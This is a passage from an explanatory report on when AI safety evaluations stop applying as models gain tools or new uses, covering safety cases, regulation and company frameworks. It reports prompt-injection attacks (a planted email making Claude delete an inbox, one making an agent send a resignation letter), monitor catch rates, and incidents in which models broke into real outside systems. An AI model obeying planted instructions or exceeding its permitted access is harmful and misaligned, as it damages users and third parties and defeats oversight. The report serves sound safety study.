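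An argument that meets these conditions holds in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power, so it should still hold if the deployment scope changes. However, giving the model new tools can invalidate the argument. A model that loses track of long plans may manage them with a file for notes, and one that makes calculation mistakes may stop making them when it can run code. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that abilities can emerge from the software around a model as well as from further training. Testers therefore have to give the model the best tools it could plausibly get later, not just the ones it has.

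Developers also can't rely on inability arguments indefinitely. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expected developers to start with these arguments but be unable to use them once models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Developers then have to argue that the model won't use its abilities to do harm, which depends on its training, its safeguards and the people monitoring it.

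In the inbox case, a January finding that the model can't design a biological weapon could still hold in June. A finding that it refuses to help with fraud needs to be tested again, since models refuse less often when they have tools. Nobody can argue that the model is unable to delete mail, because any model that can use the mail tool can do that.

### How a safety case shows what an approval relies on

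A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them.

For example, the company might claim that its mail agent will not permanently destroy messages that users want to keep. It could argue that the agent moves mail to a bin instead of erasing it, that the bin keeps messages for 30 days, and that users check the bin in that time. Test results would support the first point, the software's settings the second, and a study of users the third. If another team later shortens the period to one day to save storage, anyone who reads the safety case can see that the argument no longer works. A test report that only recorded 1,000 clean runs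 wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would behave as before.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini didn't have what was needed.

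*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who studied the safety case part-time for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and stating some of its weaknesses, but they couldn't tell whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and filters. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a research team or by a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Gmail and Android. It also gave no conditions under which it would expire. Yet developers work to improve some of the abilities the model was judged to lack, because they make a model more useful.

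The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both failures happened without anyone hiding anything, because the faulty code had access to important systems and the usual checks failed to stop it. A model in the same position could do similar damage without stealth, so testers learn little about the danger from testing its stealth unless they also know what it can reach.

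A follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a customer could rely on DeepMind's case. The test used a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share workplaces with people and wants a Gemini coding agent to write the robots' software. Team members played the safety expert and the manager who has to decide.

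They found that the case didn't carry over, for three reasons. It assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model. It ruled out only severe harm, which the earlier reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion or comparable casualties, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. And objections to it remained unanswered even for Google.

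RobotCorp's team narrowed the plan from general use across the company to a coding agent for product developers, and added monitoring and ways to shut the agent down. They still had no evidence that the new controls would work, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in it. The claim would expire after three months, and a move from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would require a new check before the agent could add code to the product again.

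RobotCorp is fictional, and its team had no real robots or code to test. The exercise still shows concretely what a customer would need from a developer. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a list of the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as makers of parts for cars and railways already do.

A safety case can also become a formality that people write after the real decision. Feakins and colleagues think many AI safety cases risk this because they are based on tests that found nothing wrong with a finished model. Aircraft engineers instead base their safety argument on decisions made throughout a plane's design, and they keep it up to date until the plane goes out of service. On this view, a company should start revising the case for its chat assistant when it first plans the mailbox, while it can still change the design.

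### Reused approvals in rockets, medical devices and drugs

Other industries have relied on old approvals for much longer. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The cause was in a guidance unit that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss of the rocket to software in its navigation unit that converted a measurement related to sideways speed into a whole number that could not exceed 32,767. The value never came close to that limit on Ariane 4, so the engineers had left the conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed about five times as quickly, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had already failed the same way. The main computer then treated the unit's error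 data as flight data and steered the rocket off course.

The software did on Ariane 5 exactly what it had done on Ariane 4. Its earlier record was genuine, but it showed only that the software worked on Ariane 4's flight path. The calculation that overflowed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after take-off, and the engineers had kept it because it had worked before. The European Space Agency (ESA, 1996) reported that the extensive tests did not include an adequate test of the guidance unit. Simulating the new flight path with the real unit would have exposed the fault on the ground. Furniss reported in Flight International that the inquiry's recommended changes could cost up to $320 million.

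In the rocket's case, one large change of conditions made an old approval worthless, but approvals can also lose their value gradually. Most regulated medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, its predicate. The new device can later be the predicate for another. After several such steps, a device may have little in common with the first one, even if each closely resembled its predicate.

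An assistant's uses can widen in the same way. A company might let its chat model draft emails, then send them after the user agrees, then archive old mail, and finally delete it without asking. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, it may never find a change that seems big enough to need new tests.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* followed 35,176 devices, of which makers had recalled 4,007 (11.4%) by the end of 2020. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled themselves. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, so age alone doesn't make an approval a bad basis for comparison.

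US rules let makers seek authorization for a new medical device by comparing it with an earlier one, called a predicate, even if the predicate has had the most serious type of recall, for a fault that could well injure or kill someone. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that of 156 devices with such a recall between 2017 and 2021, 56 had a predicate with one too. Devices with such a predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a serious recall that similar devices had (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

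Neither study proves that reusing approvals caused the recalls. Some kinds of device are dangerous by nature, which would lead to recalls of both the old device and the new one. Nearly nine in ten devices in the larger study had no recall. But the results suggest that AI companies should check what has happened to the earlier product since its approval. A company that justifies its mail agent by comparing it to an earlier one should know whether the earlier agent has deleted people's mail.

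Drug regulators have a more careful method for applying evidence from one group to another. Trials on children are hard to run, and it is wrong to run unnecessary ones, so regulators sometimes accept evidence from adults. ICH E11A, a guideline adopted by the International Council for Harmonisation in 2024, sets out when they should. A company first has to argue that the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are similar enough in adults and children. It then has to identify what remains uncertain and plan studies to address it. The less certain the similarity, the more evidence the company needs from children, up to a full trial.

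For some epileptic seizures, for instance, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts adult trials as evidence that a drug also works in young children. The company must still find a dose that produces similar levels of the drug in children's blood, and collect safety data from children.

An AI company could do the same thing with its January tests. It might argue that the model will write polite and accurate emails as an agent because it already does so in chat, then check this on a modest number of agent runs. It has no earlier evidence about deletion, so it needs a full set of tests for that. Drug companies have an advantage because doctors have long studied how children's bodies differ from adults' and can measure a drug in the blood. Researchers don't yet have a comparable way to measure how similarly a model processes chats and agent runs, so an AI company should rely less on the argument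 and more on the new tests.

### When the law requires a new assessment

Lawmakers also have to decide which changes make an old AI assessment out of date. The EU's AI Act addresses this mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety parts in certain products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose (the use and conditions the provider has specified).

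The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that a provider can therefore save itself later work by defining the first assessment broadly. It adds that EU product guidance doesn't require anyone to repeat tests on parts that a modification leaves unaffected. Carrying approval over in this way is reasonable as long as someone has checked that those parts are unaffected.

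That check can be difficult. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program predicts how risky surgery will be for each patient, and another uses this prediction to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan that the assessors accepted, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm program now receives predictions unlike those it was tested with, so it may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

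Article 25 of the AI Act covers companies that change somebody else's system. Suppose a firm licenses a general chat assistant and turns it into a tool that ranks job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, as of 27 July 2026, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must help by supplying technical documents, known limitations and access for testing. RobotCorp lacked similar help. However, the developer doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which may take only one sentence in its terms.

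Ordinary mail handling isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the company in the inbox case could give its chat assistant full control of people's mailboxes without a conformity assessment, even though this changes the risk far more than many updates to a hiring tool would. It is less clear whether the agent remains outside the high-risk category if a manager asks it to sort her mail and it starts ranking the job applications it finds. CERRE thinks Article 25 suits such cases poorly because it assumes somebody deliberately chose the new purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as high-risk.

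Most of these duties also do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. ComplexDiscovery gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under these rules, a company that modifies another developer's model can become the provider of a new one if the modification uses a third as much computing power as the original training. Connecting a model to a mailbox takes no training, so it would never meet this threshold.

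The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more weight to use. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models, whose developers have to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They have to update the report when they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for example because the model has been given more tools or built into other products. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to making the January approval expire when the company connects the mailbox. But the Code covers large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, and a developer could reasonably conclude that mailbox access doesn't affect its explanation of why those risks are acceptable.

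The Code also lets a developer skip evaluation by outside experts if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must do no better than the old one on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and there must be no known difference in its design, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably add to the risk. This resembles the 510(k) route but sets a stricter standard for similarity, since a company couldn't treat a model with new tools as equivalent just because it had the same test scores.

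*California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to publish how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

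The three sets of rules would treat changes to the company's assistant differently, assuming that its model is powerful enough for the Code and SB 53 to cover it and that it has signed the Code:

| What the company does | AI Act's high-risk rules | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects the unchanged model to mailboxes | No new assessment | New risk assessment first, if the old explanation may no longer hold | Probably no new report, unless the company counts new tools as a modification of the model |
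| Trains the model further on agent runs | No new assessment | The same | New report if the company judges the change substantial |
| Sells the mail agent for ranking job applicants | Conformity assessment, from December 2027 | The same | Probably no new report if the model is unchanged |

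## What do companies test when a chat model becomes an agent?

The law leaves most decisions about retesting an ordinary mail agent to the company that builds it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what protection the model needs and what would make the company test again. They also publish system cards, which report what they tested for particular models and products.

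### What triggers new tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests again when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that no existing report on safeguards addresses. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only its own staff use them), and significant new features that make the reports on an existing model "no longer reasonably applicable".

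The example about new features comes close to a rule about changed use. If OpenAI connected a chat model to mailboxes and it was unclear whether the framework required new tests, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, would decide. Deleting the wrong messages falls far short of severe harm, so the committee could reasonably leave the old reports unchanged.

OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most deployments need few new ones and little extra stress-testing. This makes sense for some safeguards, such as a filter that catches questions about nerve gas. It should work about as well in a mail agent as in a chat window, at least when people ask openly. But one reason OpenAI accepts for trusting a model is that it has no channel through which to do harm, and this no longer holds once the model has a mail account.

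Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Giving an existing model new tools doesn't require an extra analysis, so a change of use alone could wait for the next report.

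Even so, Anthropic's thresholds are for "capability or usage", and one of them depends heavily on use. It covers AI systems that people rely on a great deal, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they do. A model could cross this threshold without further training if a company gave it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

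Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the decision to test depends most on capability. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Giving an unchanged model access to a mailbox doesn't create a later version, so this rule doesn't apply.

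| What changes | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model becomes more capable | New tests before release | Extra analysis if the gain is significant | New assessment if the gain could undermine the old justification |
| The same model gets new tools | New tests if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Nothing until the next Risk Report | No automatic reassessment |
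| More people get access | Releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning can trigger tests; more users alone are not on the list | Nothing until the next Risk Report | Reviewers consider the scale of release if the model has reached a tracked danger level |
| Staff use the model internally | New tests for significant agents that extend the frontier | Extra analysis if the risks are significantly greater | Review of high-risk uses once the model reaches certain danger levels |

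Companies have a reasonable case for testing by capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind try to test a model with the best supporting software they can give it, so that the result also covers products not yet built. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in use. This is the inability argument again, so it doesn't cover mistakes that any mail agent is able to make, such as deleting the wrong mail.

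All three companies also decide for themselves whether a trigger has occurred. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but objected that it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticised internal judgement and limited outside accountability.

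OpenAI has a further framework for its legal duties. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it includes the EU duty to revise model reports if new integrations increase risk. This duty again concerns only large-scale dangers. Tests for ordinary accidents, such as emailing the wrong person, appear in the system cards for agents.

### From GPT-4o to Operator

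In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, the model then behind its chat assistant, with further reinforcement learning. For Operator's system card, OpenAI reused some of GPT-4o's results, repeated other assessments to account for the browser, and added tests that a chat model had not needed.

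| Question | Result for Operator | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is it for persuasion and cyberattacks? | Medium and low | Taken from GPT-4o |
| How dangerous is it for biological weapons and acting autonomously? | Low for both | Assessed again with browser use |
| Does it refuse harmful tasks? | Refused 97% of a test set on illegal activities and purchases | New tasks for an agent |
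| Does it make mistakes on ordinary tasks? | 13 mistakes in 100 tasks, before safeguards | New |
| Does it ask before risky actions? | On average 92% of the time, across 607 tasks | New |
| Does it follow instructions planted on web pages? | In 23% of 31 difficult scenarios, down from 62% without safeguards | New |

OpenAI had good grounds for reusing GPT-4o's cyberattack rating for Operator, because it had tested GPT-4o's hacking with command-line tools, which are more useful for an attack than a browser. Reusing the persuasion rating is harder to defend. That rating came from studies of whether GPT-4o's articles and conversations changed people's opinions, but Operator could also go to a website and post what it had written.

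Eight of the 13 mistakes found in the tests were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and they included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. GPT-4o might have described either task perfectly in chat, so comparing replies would not have shown that it would pick the wrong name or date on a screen.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It estimated that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks and fails to ask in 8% of them, and the two failures are independent, about 0.4% of tasks will contain a serious mistake that nobody had a chance to stop. The drop from 5% to 0.4% is a 92% reduction, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

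This calculation also assumes that users read each request and notice what is wrong. Experienced Claude Code users often turned off approvals altogether. A user who has confirmed fifty correct emails may well confirm the fifty-first without checking the address. Operator's 92% measures how often the agent asks for confirmation. A company would need to study users to learn how many mistakes these requests prevent.

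The tests of planted instructions, known as prompt injection, are the least reassuring. OpenAI picked the scenarios because they were difficult, so the 23% figure doesn't predict results in ordinary browsing, but an attacker can pick difficult scenarios too. OpenAI added a separate monitor that paused the agent when it detected suspicious content on the screen. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts, but OpenAI already knew about those attempts, and with so few of them, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

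OpenAI improved the monitor with one day of red-teaming and updates. Before that, it had caught only 79% of the same kind of attempts. This shows that safeguards outside the model can cover a gap in its training before a new model is trained. But a safeguard's measured catch rate can also go out of date quickly, since attackers can find new methods in a day too.

### ChatGPT agent and its 2026 successors

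ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a command line and access to accounts such as email. According to its system card, OpenAI repeated the tests of planted instructions and compared the new agent with an earlier model based on o3. The agent resisted 95% of attempts to distract it with irrelevant instructions on web pages, up from 82% for the earlier model. It resisted 67% of attempts to make it actively send private data elsewhere, up from 58%.

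So the ability to ignore planted instructions had improved unevenly, and it was weakest where a mail agent most needs it. OpenAI responded partly by launching ChatGPT agent without ordinary ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which an attacker might have extracted. Limiting the product this way was sensible, because training had not fixed the failure. If OpenAI later switched memory on, the product would no longer be the one tested at launch.

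OpenAI also raised its low rating for biological weapons. It treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any product, and turned on the safeguards that the framework requires at that level. It described the step as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a weapon. This is roughly how a critic of reused approvals would want the framework to work.

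OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists Operator and deep research, along with chat models, among the releases for which the company published findings. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on the chat model's card alone when it releases a major agent. Risk ratings have changed a great deal since OpenAI applied GPT-4o's low rating for cyberattacks to Operator. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

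OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, the same month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) describes how they can act without waiting for a request, and can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Operator's 92% came from tasks that a user had set, and that user is likely to be nearby and to know what the agent is trying to do. A confirmation request at three in the morning about a task the user never set needs a separate test, because the agent may wait safely for an answer or may treat an old permission as covering the new purchase.

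### Claude and Gemini in the browser

Anthropic gave Claude the ability to use a computer in October 2024. It reassessed the model with this new skill and concluded that the model could stay at the same safety level. Anthropic also argued that it was better to introduce computer use while models were still fairly weak, so that people could learn about the problems while the stakes were low, than to introduce it first in a much more dangerous model.

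*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports 123 tests that Anthropic ran on Claude's browser extension, based on 29 kinds of attack. Planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of the tests without new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, made before the new safeguards, an email said that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Claude was processing the user's inbox and deleted the emails without asking. With the safeguards, it recognised the email as suspicious and left the inbox alone.

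This is almost the same as the inbox case, except that a stranger wanted the deletion. Claude's owner had allowed it to process mail, and a chat evaluator would have found nothing wrong with a reply about tidying up. Anthropic could find the failure only by giving the model an inbox containing a hostile message.

Google took a different approach with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which it released to developers in October 2025. It trained the model against misuse, unexpected behaviour and planted instructions, and published a system card. It also supplied a separate service that checks each action before the developer's software carries it out. Developers could instruct the model to refuse certain actions or to ask the user first, for instance before a purchase. Google urged them to test their own systems thoroughly before launch.

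That advice is right, since Google can't know which mailbox or shop a developer will connect. But it leaves the most relevant tests to a company that may have less money and expertise. Wei and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed planted instructions more often when they moved it to different agent software, so a result from the model's developer may not hold in another company's product, even if both use the same model for the same job.

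### What agent developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish more about their agents than most companies. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked at 30 widely used agents and found only four with system cards or safety evaluations specific to the agent: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

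The team began with 95 candidates, which it found mostly through searches by language models and checked against earlier lists. Each agent had to carry out complex tasks with limited supervision, be available to the public, and work without specialist set-up. It also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from an important or valuable company, such as one worth at least $1 billion. The final list had 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for automating work in companies. These are therefore prominent products whose developers could afford to test them.

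Seven experts then looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, and at least one other person checked every entry. They used public documents and wrote to the developers, but ran no safety tests. They marked an entry "None found" if they found no public information, and "None" only if they had confirmed that the item didn't exist. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety.

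Some of the 25 agents without published results may have been tested thoroughly. A company may keep its results private because they would help attackers, or because customers never ask for them. Staufer and colleagues also recorded only information about the agent itself, not the features of the underlying model. An agent built on Claude could therefore benefit from everything Anthropic had tested and still count as having no published safety results.

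That choice makes the figures more useful for the question of reuse. If the developers of these agents rely on tests of the underlying model and publish nothing else, they are in effect asking customers to accept that those results carry over to the agent. Some developers may have good evidence that they do. But customers can't tell which developers checked and which assumed it, and the RobotCorp exercise suggests that a careful customer would need to know.

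The index covers only agents available at the end of 2025. It also favours large companies, and smaller ones are probably less likely to publish safety tests.

### What companies learn from staged release

Companies can reasonably object to demands for complete tests before release, because nobody can list everything that millions of users will ask an agent to do or everything it will encounter from strangers. A company can instead release the agent to a small group, watch what happens, fix the failures and then widen access. Meanwhile, to cover situations the agent's training didn't, the company can require confirmations, monitor the agent and limit what it can access.

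The Claude extension is a favourable example. Anthropic first offered it to 1,000 paying users in August 2025, because internal tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing. Anthropic blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services, and had it ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. By November, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) reported that an automated attacker with many attempts per scenario now succeeded about 1% of the time. Anthropic then opened the extension to more users, and acknowledged that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

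The 11.2% figure came from 123 earlier tests and the 1% figure from a new attacker, so the drop isn't a clean measurement. It is also unclear how much the 1,000 users contributed. Over the same months, Anthropic was training a new model and paying people to attack it, which together could have produced most of the improvement without any release. The pilot still limited how many people were exposed while attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and this may have been its most valuable effect.

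OpenAI had a similar experience with its Atlas browser. In December 2025, after the release, the company described an attack that starts with a hostile email in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the hostile email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI updated the agent to resist such attacks, but wrote that it didn't expect to ever solve the problem completely.

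OpenAI learned of this attack from an automated attacker it had trained, not from user reports. It found the attack after release, but with the same attacker and more time, it could in principle have found it before. Companies are right that they learn a great deal after release, but they could have learned some of it from earlier and longer tests. A company in a hurry has an obvious reason to say it could have learned those things only from users.

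Trial feedback can also mislead, as when trial users liked the GPT-4o update that flattered them. Trial users of a mail agent will notice if it is slow or asks too many questions. They are less likely to notice that it deleted an important message, and the sender isn't in the trial.

Staged release therefore works best when failures are visible, easy to undo, and affect only people who agreed to take part. A mail agent could meet these conditions fairly well if, during the trial, it moved messages to a bin for 30 days, showed the user a weekly list of them, and sent nothing to anyone else. If the company then lets the agent erase mail permanently, it will know from the trial how often the agent picks the wrong message, but not how much harm is done when that message can't be recovered.

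### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can do harm before it is released. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

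OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company's monitoring left such a gap. OpenAI had focused on staff use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Deciding what to monitor is also a judgement about deployment scope, and OpenAI in effect treated some test runs as safer than real use, although the models in them could also take actions.

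After the incident, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, starting with models at the level of one called Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and send anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

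OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to combine safeguards for training and release, and to reflect the environments in which models operate. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, accordingly distinguishes between research on models confined to isolated environments, use by staff, and release to the public. This is a step towards assessing how a model is used as well as the model itself.

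Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines a similar problem at the company. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access.

Anthropic gave the models permission to attack simulated targets, which it could do because the targets were supposed to be part of its test. But the simulated setting didn't exist. Anthropic could not give permission to attack systems that belonged to somebody else, whatever the instructions said, and the owners of those systems had not agreed to anything.

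Anthropic blamed the models as well as the configuration. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal what they did. A careful human tester with permission to attack a practice network would stop on finding what looked like a real company's data. A model should do the same, even when it has been told that everything is simulated.

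The incidents also complicate approval, because a test result from a simulation supports release only if the model would behave the same way outside it. The four cases are a strong reason not to discount bad results from simulations, even when a model seems to have taken risks because it thought nothing was real. The models went on taking risks when there was evidence that the systems were real. The cases don't give the same support for trusting good results, because a model that suspects a test might also behave better than usual.

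For a mail agent, the equivalent mistake would be to test deletion on an invented mailbox accidentally connected to a real one. The company could reduce the danger by checking the connection itself rather than relying on the model to notice. In some tests, it should also tell the agent that the mailbox is a copy when the contents suggest it is real, and see whether the agent stops to ask.

### Assessors inside the companies

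Most of the evidence in frameworks and system cards comes from the company that wants to release the product. OpenAI has also let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, and attempts to evade oversight, among other things. Such tests usually come just before a release, so they may provide little evidence about how the company uses the model before then or what it adds to it afterwards.

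For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. Repeating it could reveal changes in use that happen without a release, but the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

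In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The Responsible Scaling Policy alone requires much less. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for it, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

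OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Each works in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, within a scope agreed with the company. The arrangements include conversations with employees, a process for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

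An assessor who can talk to employees may learn before launch that a tested model is about to get new tools, while someone who relies on the system card would learn this only afterward. But the agreed scope of the assessment could still exclude the product that uses those tools. If the company in the inbox case brought in assessors to examine its monitoring, they might do that well and never test the mail agent. Assessors would be more useful on this question if their agreement required the company to notify them of any major new tool or permission and let them request tests before users received it.

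## What happens when a general model is put to medical or military use?

A chat assistant can do serious harm without email access or any other tool. If a user describes a sudden, severe headache and gets a reply advising rest, she may stay at home with bleeding around her brain. The model has only produced text, which is all its developer approved it to do, but the mistake does far more harm than a bad recipe would.

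Higher costs reduce the error rate that people should accept. Suppose a right answer is worth B to the user, a wrong answer costs her H, and the model is wrong at a rate p. On average she gains from using it if

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B / (B + H)

If a ruined dinner does four times as much harm as a good recipe does good, the model can be wrong up to 20% of the time before it does more harm than good. If a missed emergency does 1,000 times as much harm as a good answer does good, the limit is about 0.1%. The company in the inbox case ran 1,000 tests without a failure, which put the model's failure rate below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble the questions that sick people ask.

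The formula compares the model with no advice at all. But even a fairly unreliable model may help a person who can't reach a doctor, while a good one may leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have gone to hospital. A fair test therefore has to compare the model with whatever people would have done without it.

Users also differ in how well they can catch mistakes. An office worker can check a summary against the original document, but a patient usually can't tell whether advice about her symptoms is right. A doctor often can, and can also examine the patient. Good results with doctors therefore don't show that the same model is safe for patients.

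The standard for a good reply also changes. An annotator might prefer a reply about a headache because it is clear and reassuring. A doctor might reject the same reply because doctors are expected to ask about warning signs before reassuring anyone. This illustrates Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument that what counts as good depends on the role.

### Good exam scores and poor results with the public

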